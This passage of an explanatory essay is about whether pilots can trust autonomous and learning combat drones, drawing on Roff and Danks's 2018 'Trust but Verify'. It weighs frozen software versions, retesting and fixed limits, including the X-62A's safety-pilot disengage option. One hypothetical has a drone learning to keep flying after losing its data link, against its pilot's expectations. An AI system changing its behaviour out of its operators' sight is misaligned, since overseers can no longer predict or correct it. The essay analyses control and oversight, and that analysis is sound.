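All of these ways to earn trust assume that a machine will keep behaving as it does now. Heather Roff and David Danks challenged that assumption in *Trust but Verify*, a 2018 article about autonomous weapons. They distinguish two kinds of trust, one of which depends on predictability. Pilots trust an altimeter in this way. But they argue that a truly autonomous weapon will choose its own actions as circumstances change, so in war it will not be predictable enough for that kind of trust.

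Roff and Danks argue that people can trust human comrades, who are also unpredictable, because they understand each other's values, beliefs and dispositions. A pilot may not know which way a wingman will turn but, after months of training together, can be sure that the wingman will not abandon the flight. In 2018, Roff and Danks saw no way for soldiers to gain such an understanding of an autonomous weapon, because of how the military buys and deploys weapons and trains people to use them.

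Software that keeps learning makes the difficulty worse because it can make a pilot's experience out of date. Suppose a pilot has flown 50 missions with a drone that always turns back when it loses its data link. The software then learns from other squadrons' missions that drones succeed more often if they carry on, so the drone starts to do that. The change may improve results on average, but the pilot will still expect the drone to turn back, and may fire on it because no friendly drone should be there.

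One reply is to freeze the software. Engineers can train it on the ground, test it and release it as a numbered version that does not change in flight. Pilots' experience then remains valid until the next release, when instructors can tell them what has changed. This deals with the data link example but only part of Roff and Danks's argument, since a frozen system can still behave unexpectedly in a new situation. An enemy who learns how the drone behaves can also exploit that knowledge until the next release.

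Another reply is to retest each new version. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in 100, testers need about 300 flights without a failure. That may be practical for a version that will last for years, but not for software that changes as often as the X-62A's did. Testers can run most of the flights in simulation and repeat every scenario that caused trouble, which makes retesting much cheaper. They would still need some real flights, as DARPA's move from the simulator to the X-62A showed, and a change that fixes a common fault could introduce a rare one that the tests miss.

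The third reply is to limit the task. Auto-GCAS shows that pilots can trust a machine without understanding its values if its job is narrow enough and it does that job reliably. Designers can do the same for a learning system by setting fixed limits on where it may fly, how close it may come to other aircraft and when it may use a weapon. The X-62A team took a step in this direction by training and testing its AI to obey rules on collision avoidance and clear lines of fire, and by giving the safety pilot an independent way to disengage it.

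Fixed limits work best where engineers can state exactly what must not happen. Software can use a jet's speed, its position and a map to calculate whether the jet is about to hit a mountain. It can't calculate as simply whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile, so for that decision a pilot would still have to trust the part of the system that learns.
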